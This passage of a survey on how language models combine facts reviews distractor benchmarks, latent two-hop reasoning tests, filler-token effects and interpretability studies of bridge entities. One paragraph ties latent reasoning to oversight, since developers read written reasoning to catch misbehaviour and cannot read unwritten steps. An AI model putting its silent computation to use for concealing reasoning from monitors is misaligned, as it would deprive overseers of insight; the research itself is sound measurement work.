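| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |

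The hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 57%, while CRiT-QA's false chains caused a drop of at most 13%. Gemini scored highest without distractors, but DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost much less of their scores when distractors were added (16% and 24%). The effect also depends on the dataset. On SealQA, another question-answering test in the collection, hard negatives lowered Gemini's score by only 1.6 points.

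The kind of distractor may explain much of the difference. A model has grounds to reject a false hop in CRiT-QA because the hop states a different relation from the one in the question. Lee and colleagues filtered their distractors to remove any that helped the model. A text that gave another answer to the question would pass that filter, leaving the model with two conflicting sources and perhaps no way to tell which is correct. Bhuiya and colleagues had checked their own distractors for such contradictions. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Gemini skipped a hop or joined the right facts and then relied on the wrong document.

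The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure is for the smallest DeepSeek model, which has eight billion parameters. Lee and colleagues calculated it using the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a great deal of weight. With hard negatives, the model scored 0.8 on a test of retail customer-service tasks, and that one result pulled its harmonic mean across the eleven tests down to 6.3. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

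Lee and colleagues also trained three open models to cope with distractors, using questions from other sources. When they rewarded the small DeepSeek model for correct answers, its MuSiQue score with hard negatives rose from 8.1 to 34.3. Adding a reward for picking out the useful source lowered the MuSiQue score slightly, to 30.3, but raised the average across the eleven tests. Qwen3-4B improved much less with the reward for correct answers, from 17.5 to 22.4.

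The small DeepSeek model's gain fits the idea that it could already join facts but the misleading text had hindered it. The distractor would then have triggered what Millière and Rathkopf call an interfering mechanism. But the training may also have taught the model something new. Even after training, it scored well below the 60.0 it had reached without the misleading text.

### How much harm the first distractors do

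Gao and colleagues kept the amount of text constant and changed how much of it was distracting. Their hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search engine retrieved for the question but that didn't contain the answer. They filled the remaining space with either a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. Of the four datasets they used, only HotpotQA was multi-hop. A language model judged whether the answers were right.

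The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA with 128,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) as the share of hard distractors rises.

| Model | Other text | 0% hard | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | repeated sentences | 70.0 | 60.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | repeated sentences | 68.5 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | repeated sentences | 90.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 69.0 |
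| Llama-3.1-8B | random passages | 49.0 | 51.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | random passages | 24.5 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | random passages | 69.0 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 69.5 |

Gao and colleagues found that when the filler was repeated sentences, the first 10% of hard distractors caused at least two-thirds of the total drop in all three models.

They explain it by the way a model divides its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text when it produces the next word. The weights always add up to 1, so passages compete for them. Let *p* be the hard share of the distractor text. Let *a* be the total pull of that text if it were all filler, and *b* its pull if it were all hard, both relative to the gold passage. Ignoring the question and instructions, the gold passage receives this share of attention:

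1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*)

Gao and colleagues measured attention in the small part of Llama-3.1-8B that does most to locate relevant passages. They found that hard distractor text received about 340 times as much attention as the same amount of other distractor text. At that ratio, when a tenth of the distractor text is hard, it receives about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors, so adding more hard passages can raise that share only slightly.

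The formula predicts the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop. It implies that the first 10% would cut attention to the gold passage by about 97%, but Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell by only about a third. Gao and colleagues also tried to sharpen the model's attention by changing a setting in the formula that produces the attention weights, which should have favoured the gold passage. Accuracy fell, probably because the model had never trained with that setting.

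The effect nearly disappears when the other text consists of random passages. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 69.0 with all-random distractors and 69.5 with all-hard ones, so at this length unrelated articles lowered the score about as much as related ones. Topic mattered more in shorter texts. At 64,000 tokens, the same model scored 82.0 with random passages and 72.0 with hard ones.

Filtering produced a similar result. Gao and colleagues started with about 131,000 tokens and removed either hard or random passages. As the text shrank to 47,000 tokens, both methods raised accuracy by about the same amount, so the benefit came from shortening the text. Removing hard passages worked better than removing random ones only when almost no hard passages were left.

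HotpotQA's own distractors are much like Gao and colleagues' hard passages, so the models in the 2024 experiment already had a full set of related distractors when Bhuiya and colleagues added the fake ones. The fakes still lowered the models' scores, which competition from text on the same topic can't easily explain. They probably did so by offering a specific wrong answer. CRiT-QA doesn't allow the same inference, because the models tested on it had no distractors before Yun and colleagues added the false chains.

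### A medical test without supplied text

Plausible wrong paths can also appear among the options of a multiple-choice question. *Shattering the Shortcut* (Zi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in ShatterMed-QA, a set of 10,558 medical questions in English and Chinese. In the main test, which uses the recall setting, each question describes a patient and leaves out the bridge, the biological mechanism that leads to the answer. One of the three wrong options results from a closely related mechanism. In diabetes, for example, one kind of chemical build-up harms bone-forming cells and another harms the cells that insulate nerves, so nerve damage is the tempting wrong answer to a question about the first.

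Before generating the questions from a network of medical concepts, Zi and colleagues removed very common terms such as "blood" and "inflammation", which they feared would let models link a patient to an answer without the real mechanism. In the Chinese network, this increased the average shortest path between concepts only from 3.549 steps to 3.603. The removed terms also remain in a model's memory, so it can still use "inflammation" as a shortcut if the answer options allow it.

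According to the abstract, leading models fall into these traps at "a staggering rate", with a figure of 53% for GPT-5-mini. That figure is the share of the model's errors in which it chose the tempting option. GPT-5-mini answered 96.8% of the hard English questions and 96.3% of the hard Chinese ones correctly. It got 66 of the 2,019 hard questions wrong and chose the tempting option in 35 of them, or 1.7% of all the hard questions.

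Zi and colleagues argue that the 35 errors reveal a shortcut, because a model picking wrong options at random would have chosen the tempting one only 22 times. But random choice is the wrong comparison, because a doctor who is unsure of an answer will also pick the most plausible option, and finding it plausible takes some knowledge of medicine. BioMistral-7B, the weakest model in the test, chose the tempting option in only 26% of its 951 errors, which is below chance.

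Zi and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the passage containing the missing mechanism, mixed in with other documents, and the model corrected two-thirds of its errors. They conclude that the model had lacked the facts more than the ability to combine them. This is plausible for many of the questions, but a passage that explains the mechanism may also give away the answer.

Three physicians reviewed the 327 hard Chinese questions and judged 21 incorrect, 9 out of date and 33 ambiguous, leaving 264 (80.7%) they considered sound. GPT-5-mini matched the answer key on all but 12 of the 327, so it must have matched the key on at least 9 of the 21 questions they judged incorrect. It may have learned the same mistakes from textbooks, or the wording may contain a cue unrelated to medicine. In either case, its near-perfect score isn't clear evidence that it worked through the hidden mechanism.

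### The newest models

None of these four distractor studies covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-6, Gemini 4 or their successors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so their scores don't show what the best models can do in late 2026.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can handle, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on the stricter measure, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

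Each original prompt targets a single skill, so this is not a multi-hop test. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, so occasional errors could account for much of the drop that Kelly and colleagues found. Similarly, a model that always follows certain false chains could get the same CRiT-QA score as one that makes occasional errors on any question, but only the consistent errors would be strong evidence of a shortcut. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking each question several times with different invented names, which Yun and colleagues' automated method can supply.

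## Tests in which the model must answer without writing out its reasoning

In most of the tests so far, the facts were in the prompt or the model could write out its steps. Some researchers remove both aids, so the model must combine facts it learned separately during training and reply with only the answer.

Writing out the steps would make the task much easier. A model that writes "Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984" has turned a question about the year of Johansson's birth into a single-hop question about 1984. Without such help, the model has to rely on latent reasoning, which means recalling one fact and using it to recall another before producing the first word of its answer. Latent reasoning also matters to AI developers, because they read models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour and can't read steps that a model never writes down.

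### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues define the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023) as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both single-hop parts correctly. They found a gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year a certain celebrity was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports the same gap in newer models, on tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

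The gap measures failures, so it doesn't show whether a model's correct answers came from joining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Sohee Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer in each of the 8,693 celebrity questions. They found at least one such document for 85.3% of the questions. A model trained on those documents could have learned to link the celebrity to the answer directly, without using the country or year that connects them.

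That percentage shows how many questions were open to a shortcut, not how often models took one. For three of the 17 question types, the search found a shared document every time. One type asks for the capital of the celebrity's country, which a biography could easily mention. The other two ask for the country's latitude and longitude, rounded to a whole number. A page about an actor can contain the number 40 for many reasons unrelated to latitude, so such a match is weak evidence of a shortcut. But Yang and colleagues will also have missed some shared documents, because they searched only one collection and didn't try every alternative name.

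### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset to exclude two kinds of shortcut. They illustrate both with the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson is the head entity, 1984 is the bridge and the United States is the answer.

A subject-object shortcut links the head entity straight to the answer. Johansson's name and "United States" often appear in the same text because she is American, so a model could answer "United States" to almost any question about her that asks for a country. A relation-object shortcut links the wording of the question to a common answer. If "United States" often follows "the country of" in the training text, a model might give that answer whoever the question is about.

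Yang and colleagues built the dataset in four steps:

1. Choose pairs of linked facts from Wikidata. Each fact should be fairly well known, but the combination should be unlikely to appear in ordinary text. Questions with a second, easier link between head and answer are left out. The Johansson question fails here, because the United States is also where she was born.
2. Remove names that give away the bridge. "University of Washington" suggests the United States, for example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku tried to guess each country from the name alone, and a correct guess by either one ruled the question out. Natalie Portman passed this test because her name doesn't suggest Israel, where she was born.
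3. Turn the facts into unfinished sentences for the model to complete. This produced about 100,000 questions.
4. Discard every question whose head and answer appear in the same document, under any of their names, in six public collections of training text. The collections contain about 4.8 billion unique documents. About 32,000 questions survived.

They then thinned out the largest group, the questions that go through a year, and ended up with 7,232 questions.

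The search for shared documents can't be exact, because most AI companies don't publish their training data. Yang and colleagues therefore rechecked the questions whose bridge was a country, removing any whose head and answer appeared together in Google Search, which covers about 400 billion documents. Only five models had at least 30 usable questions left. Their scores fell by an average of 3% in relative terms, so documents missing from the original search probably don't explain the results for countries.

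The scoring deals with guesses. A model first has to answer both single-hop parts correctly. It then completes the two-hop sentence, with an instruction not to explain. If the answer is right, Yang and colleagues ask again with "the person" in place of the name, and once more with the first hop missing altogether. A model that still gives the right answer may have been guessing, so they exclude the question. They also exclude replies that name the bridge before the answer or list several candidates. Latent composability is the score on what remains:

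latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions whose two facts the model knows

The rule about guessing removes only correct answers. The model may have reached some of these by joining the facts, even though it could also have guessed them, so the score may be slightly too low.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. In the two best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (both from 2024), latent composability depended almost entirely on the type of bridge entity.

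| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. On a dataset split evenly between these two types, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. Yang and colleagues point out that a dataset of mostly country questions would have made the models look much stronger.

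The country results are good evidence that these models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning. A typical question asks for the national anthem of the country where a particular university is located. GPT-4o may have recognised the country from some university names that the two weaker models could not match to a country, which would make the first hop easy. It would still have to get from the country to the anthem without writing the country down.

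Nobody knows why models do so much better with countries than with years. Yang and colleagues suggest that training data may combine facts about countries more often, but they call this an untested hypothesis.

The 5.7% for years is harder to interpret. Most of these questions ask who won a Nobel Prize or a golf tournament in the year someone was born. A model that has only a rough idea of when the person was born, and picks the winner from one of ten or twenty plausible years, will be right 5% to 10% of the time. The check for guessing wouldn't catch this, because the model needs the person's name to estimate the period. Some of the successes could therefore come from knowing only the approximate birth year. Researchers could test this by counting how many of the wrong answers were winners from neighbouring years.

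GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps, and writing them out almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Telling a model to think silently didn't help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% when Yang and colleagues told it to work step by step internally and hinted that it should use the person's year of birth. When it wrote out its steps, 96% of its remaining failures came from writing the wrong bridge entity, so it rarely failed once it had the right one.

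GPT-4o could evidently join these facts, so a low latent score shows only that it usually couldn't do so in the processing available before its first word. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, that limit is an auxiliary factor if the question is whether the model can join facts at all, but it is part of what the test measures if the question is whether the model can do so without writing out its reasoning.

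To see how much the precautions mattered, Yang and colleagues made a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but no filtering, and scored it without excluding guesses. Average latent composability was about three times as high. They changed the questions and the scoring together, so the comparison doesn't show which shortcut raised the score more.

### Invented facts that the model learns separately

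Even a search of billions of documents can't prove that a model never saw a given head and answer together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts and fine-tuning models on them. In one of their chains, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

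They made 693 chains of this kind. For 450 of them, the training data contained the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to join facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts, each in 30 different wordings. The test consisted of the two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the test when they could write out their steps. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also measured the probabilities that the two open models gave to different cities. The correct city was about as probable as one taken from another question, so these models weren't narrowly missing the right answer.

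The order in which a model stores its facts does not seem to explain the failure. A language model processes its input through a fixed series of layers, so if it retrieves birthplaces in an early layer and spouses in a later one, it identifies Hay too late to retrieve her birthplace. But if facts were scattered across layers at random, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be near 50% rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to store the spouses in earlier layers than the birthplaces, and it still failed.

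The models did better when the two facts appeared together. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a chain in the same training document, Llama 3 answered some of the test questions without written steps. They note that a model trained on a document containing both Russ and Showing can learn to predict one from the other, which would be a subject-object shortcut. Llama 3 also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts along with those of ten other chains, so that it could read the facts instead of recalling them.

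Their best evidence for latent reasoning comes from chains with one invented fact and one real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No document in its original training could have linked the woman to Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out any steps. If it recalled the two facts independently, it could recall both for about 64% of the questions and combined them correctly in about 31% of those cases.

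Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence that language models can reason latently over two hops, and it's hard to see what shortcut could explain it. They can't say why one real fact makes such a difference. Their study is a reason not to rely only on tests with wholly invented facts or only on tests with real ones. Tests with invented facts suggest that models can't join facts silently, but this may be an effect of teaching the facts through fine-tuning. Tests with real facts can suggest that models routinely join them silently, but the models may have already seen the answers.

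A model can also fail to combine two facts when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asks for a birth year. A guess would be right a third of the time. The best models, which had eight billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens, answered about half of the questions correctly. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first. Llama 3 8B is about the same size, but Meta trained it on far more text and then trained it to follow instructions, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can combine two facts in its prompt.

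*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its review of this research that results also vary between subjects and test designs. A single score for latent reasoning can therefore mislead, even when the test has no shortcuts.

### Newer models and filler tokens

The best models have improved a great deal since 2024. A dataset from January 2026 links real facts through whole numbers. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A three-hop question might instead ask for the day of the month on which that winner was born. Answers vary enough within each type of question that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

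Without written steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% and 3.9%. GPT-4 may have failed some questions because it didn't know the facts, but missing knowledge can't be the main problem for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single hops, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first, but it did worse without written steps than the older Claude Opus 4.

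The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 depended partly on filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no useful content. The filler tokens here were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The person running the test writes the filler, so it can't contain the model's intermediate answers. But the model processes every token in its prompt, so each added token lets it do more computation before it has to answer. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. The models already had the facts and could sometimes combine them, but they needed this extra computation to do so, and a test without filler would have underestimated their ability.

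From two hops to three, Gemini's accuracy falls about as much as it would if the model had the same chance of success at each join. A two-hop question has one join and a three-hop question has two. If Gemini succeeds at each join 60% of the time, it should get 36% of the three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34%. Without filler, the same calculation predicts 21%, and the actual score was 18%. For four hops with filler, it predicts about 22%, but every model scored at or near chance. Gemini therefore seems to reach a limit after three hops, though the four-hop questions may also be harder because they combine different kinds of facts.

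Recalling facts in sequence seems to be harder than following links given in the prompt. When the prompt contained tables with all the possible facts for each hop, and the question and tables were repeated several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model doesn't need to recall any facts in this version, because it can match the text in one table to the text in the next. Models also did better at adding up several recalled numbers than at following a chain with the same number of facts. They can look up the numbers in a sum independently, but each lookup in a chain depends on the result of the previous one.

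Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

The main doubt about Gemini 3 Pro's results is whether the model answered without reasoning. Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning, which normally happens in a hidden stage before the reply, so the researcher who built the dataset started the model's reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. However, the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and it may sometimes have failed to pass on the hidden reasoning. The researcher estimated a little under a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores.

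There is some evidence against hidden reasoning. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made no substantial difference. Gemini also failed the four-hop questions, which should have been much easier with hidden reasoning.

Another risk is that the model has already seen the question. In January 2023, a forecasting site asked whether a language model would soon be able to name, without written steps, the element whose atomic number is the mathematician Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. On a new set of similar questions, it scored only 36% with filler. The difference may be because the cube makes the original unusually easy, or because Gemini saw discussions of the question in its training data.

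### Shortening a chain for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and tests with newly written questions suggested that it could follow longer chains than earlier models. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To identify the inventor, the model has to find Albert Einstein's birthplace, the longest river that flows through it, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, and the person that city's international airport is named after.

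Three shorter versions start further along the chain, by naming the birthplace, the river or the capital. The table shows how often Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each version correctly.

| Starting point in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace, not named | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
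| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

All four versions have the same answer and the same last steps. If Astra had memorised the answer, or guessed it from the part about the surname and the element, the starting point should have made little difference. But it did better when there were fewer links left to follow, as we would expect if it was working through the chain and sometimes failing partway. The extra step itself seems to have caused most of the drop from 62% to 20%, since Einstein's birthplace is well known and Astra is unlikely to have lacked that fact.

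The difference between 62% and 70% is only four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. The 20% for the longest version is four correct answers out of 20, and guessing might do almost as well. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that guessed a number in that range would be right about one time in seven.

Astra may also have skipped a step. If only one capital on the Danube has an airport named after an inventor, a model could find the airport without working out which capital is farthest downstream. Changing one link in the question at a time so that the answer changes, as in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, would show more clearly whether Astra uses every step.

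This was one chain in a set of only 24 questions, written by hand without systematic sampling. Another pair asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a grain. One version describes the grain as the one used to make sake, and the other describes it as the one in Japan's national drink, with Japan identified by its flag. Astra answered both correctly every time, while Sol scored 0% on the first and 5% on the second. The extra links didn't lower Astra's score, possibly because both versions were easy for it.

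Hidden reasoning is also a concern with Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has no plans to offer a setting that turns reasoning off, so outside testers must tell the model to answer immediately and rely on OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens, which was zero for every answer in these tests. OpenAI can block the reasoning in its own tests, and it also found that Astra could do far more without written steps than earlier models could, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. One possible reason is that Astra's network runs its input through some of the same layers more than once.

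Larger tests also show a jump, though they cover much more than chained facts. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, reached about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. They acknowledge that some of their questions test memory as well as reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute later made the same kind of estimate using mathematics problems. OpenAI reports the institute's results as 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

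*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a task closer to multi-hop questions, a set of 1,000 lookup problems with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. If the facts are in the prompt, as the word "lookup" suggests, the task is comparable to the tests with tables, and the score doesn't show that Astra can recall ten facts in a row. Filler tokens couldn't improve Astra's perfect score on this task, but 500 of them raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points.

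The same tests put Astra's overall time horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The range depends on the assumption that Astra would fail ten imaginary sets of harder tasks, which the researchers had to add because it did so well on many of the real ones. Without written steps, Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku problems and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a related kind of number puzzle, so success at following long chains doesn't carry over to every multi-step task.

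## What internal activity and written reasoning reveal

Astra's scores on the Einstein questions can't show what happened between the question and the answer. Researchers can look for more direct evidence inside the network, or in the reasoning a model writes out. Most evidence from inside networks comes from open models that are smaller or older than the best ones.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. Researchers can study a hidden state by translating it into words. The model's final step turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and researchers can apply the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. They can also insert the hidden state into a different prompt and have the model describe it.

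Another method is to swap one hidden state for another and see whether the answer changes. In an example from *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model that handles images answered "Ottawa, Ontario" when shown a Canadian flag. When the researchers changed the parts of its hidden states that represented the country, it answered "Athens, Attica" to the same flag and question.

Researchers can also train a small model from scratch on invented facts. Because they know everything in its training data, they can rule out a memorised answer, but a small model may not work the way a large one does.

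### Traces of the bridge entity

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, who later built SOCRATES, looked for both hops inside three Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula.

One study tested the first hop by reading the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measuring how strongly it pointed to the name Stevie Wonder. It then replaced the song with "Thriller", which has a different singer. The original song gave the stronger signal in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, where chance would be 50%. Because the song title alone might point to Stevie Wonder by association, the study also kept the title and changed the relation, for example to "a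 plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The original relation gave the stronger signal in 63% and 76% of cases, so association with the title doesn't explain the whole effect.

To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues adjusted the hidden state to strengthen the signal for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. The evidence was weaker than for the first hop, and it didn't improve with model size.

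Both tests succeeded together in 46% of cases for the smallest model when the song changed, and in 38% when the relation changed. Chance would be 25%. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. Some kinds of question gave much stronger results. For 12 of the 52 kinds, both tests succeeded more than 64% of the time in the largest model. (The paper's introduction describes these 12 as passing 80%, but the count uses the lower threshold.)

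In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked at where in the network each hop happens. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. In six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, they inserted hidden states into a prompt that gets the model to describe an entity. Lennon typically became readable at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, and Ono at the last word in later ones. This is the order we would expect if the models found the performer first and then looked up the spouse.

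Biran and colleagues then compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 9 when the model succeeded and around layer 12 when it failed. They suggest that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his wife. However, the bridge appeared later in failures in only four of the six models, and in one of those by just 0.2 layers.

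Researchers tested the explanation by taking a hidden state from a later layer and feeding it back into an earlier one, so the model ran some of its layers again. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures. The model received no new facts, so lack of knowledge can't have been the problem in those cases. However, a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a network with 32 layers has 496 pairs. Some repairs may therefore be due to chance, and the method doesn't show in advance which pair to use.

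Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity from Llama 3 8B's internal activity for 46% of the questions it answered correctly and 46% of those it got wrong, so the entity's presence did not predict whether the model would answer correctly.

The SOCRATES results show a closer link between internal activity and performance. Yang and colleagues used the same reading method on Mistral 7B and found the bridge entity more often for questions that go through a country than for those that go through a year. The best models also scored far higher on the country questions when they answered without written steps. But country names are common words that may be easier to read from a hidden state, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from a difference in reasoning.

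They also studied OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, at 557 points during its training. For 110 two-hop questions, the model knew both single facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. No training sequence had contained both the head and the answer, so the model was unlikely to be relying on a stored link between them. The order of learning is weaker evidence, because a two-hop question is harder than its parts and a model might learn to answer it later whatever method it uses.

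Longer chains don't follow the same order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the hidden states of two models on questions of up to four hops that the models had answered correctly. On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last word around layer 4, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject.

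Liu and colleagues think that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They found that this early recall influenced answers more in the weaker model and in longer chains. An answer that appears before its bridge could be a shortcut based on an association with the question's wording. It could also be one candidate that later layers check against the rest of the chain. We can't tell which from the order alone.

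### A network that knows both facts and can't join them

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by Zili Zhang, Yilin Wang and colleagues, explains how a network can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 facts, such as a made-up relation to another entity. They trained an eight-layer network on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 38,000 of those facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only on their own.

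The test questions covered every mixture of practised and unpractised facts, in pairings that had not appeared in training. The last two columns give results for a looped network, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tried as a fix.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network, invented facts | Looped network, facts from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | succeeds | 100% | 100% |
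| unpractised | practised | improves later in training | 97% | 98% |
| practised | unpractised | near chance | 97% | 79% |
| unpractised | unpractised | near chance | 84% | 66% |

The standard network learned its training questions quickly but at first couldn't answer new ones, so it had probably memorised the training questions. With more training, it learned to combine practised facts in new pairs. It never learned to use a fact as the second hop unless it had practised that fact in combination, even though it could recall the fact on its own.

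Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a swap experiment to show what changed when the network began to succeed. By layer 5, the network's hidden states contained the bridge entity. The researchers replaced one of these states with a state taken from a different fact that leads to the same entity. For example, if Ann's mother is Beth and Carl's employer is also Beth, the network should be able to use the hidden state from either fact to look up where Beth lives.

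Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong, so the network was representing the same entity differently in each context. Swaps from practised facts began to work at about the time the network learned to answer new questions about practised facts. Swaps from unpractised facts began to work later, at about the time it learned to answer questions whose first fact was unpractised. Replacing the hidden state with random noise lowered accuracy, which shows that the network was using that state.

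The first hop was therefore working, and the problem was in the second. When the network learns a single fact about Beth, her name is present at the start, so the lower layers can retrieve the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the network doesn't identify Beth until layer 5, so the upper layers must retrieve the fact. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared as second hops in training.

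Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this account by giving the upper layers extra training on the unpractised facts, using hidden states instead of names as input. Accuracy rose on the questions the model had failed, even though this training contained no two-hop questions. The looped network solves the problem more simply by running its input through the same four layers twice, so the layers that look up single facts in the first pass are available for the second hop in the second.

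### Why larger models can still succeed

Looping doesn't always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) split 1,000 invented entities into two groups and taught their networks facts about both. The two-hop training sentences covered only one group. A standard network, a plain looped network and an earlier looped design called DiscoLoop each correctly answered at most 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the other group.

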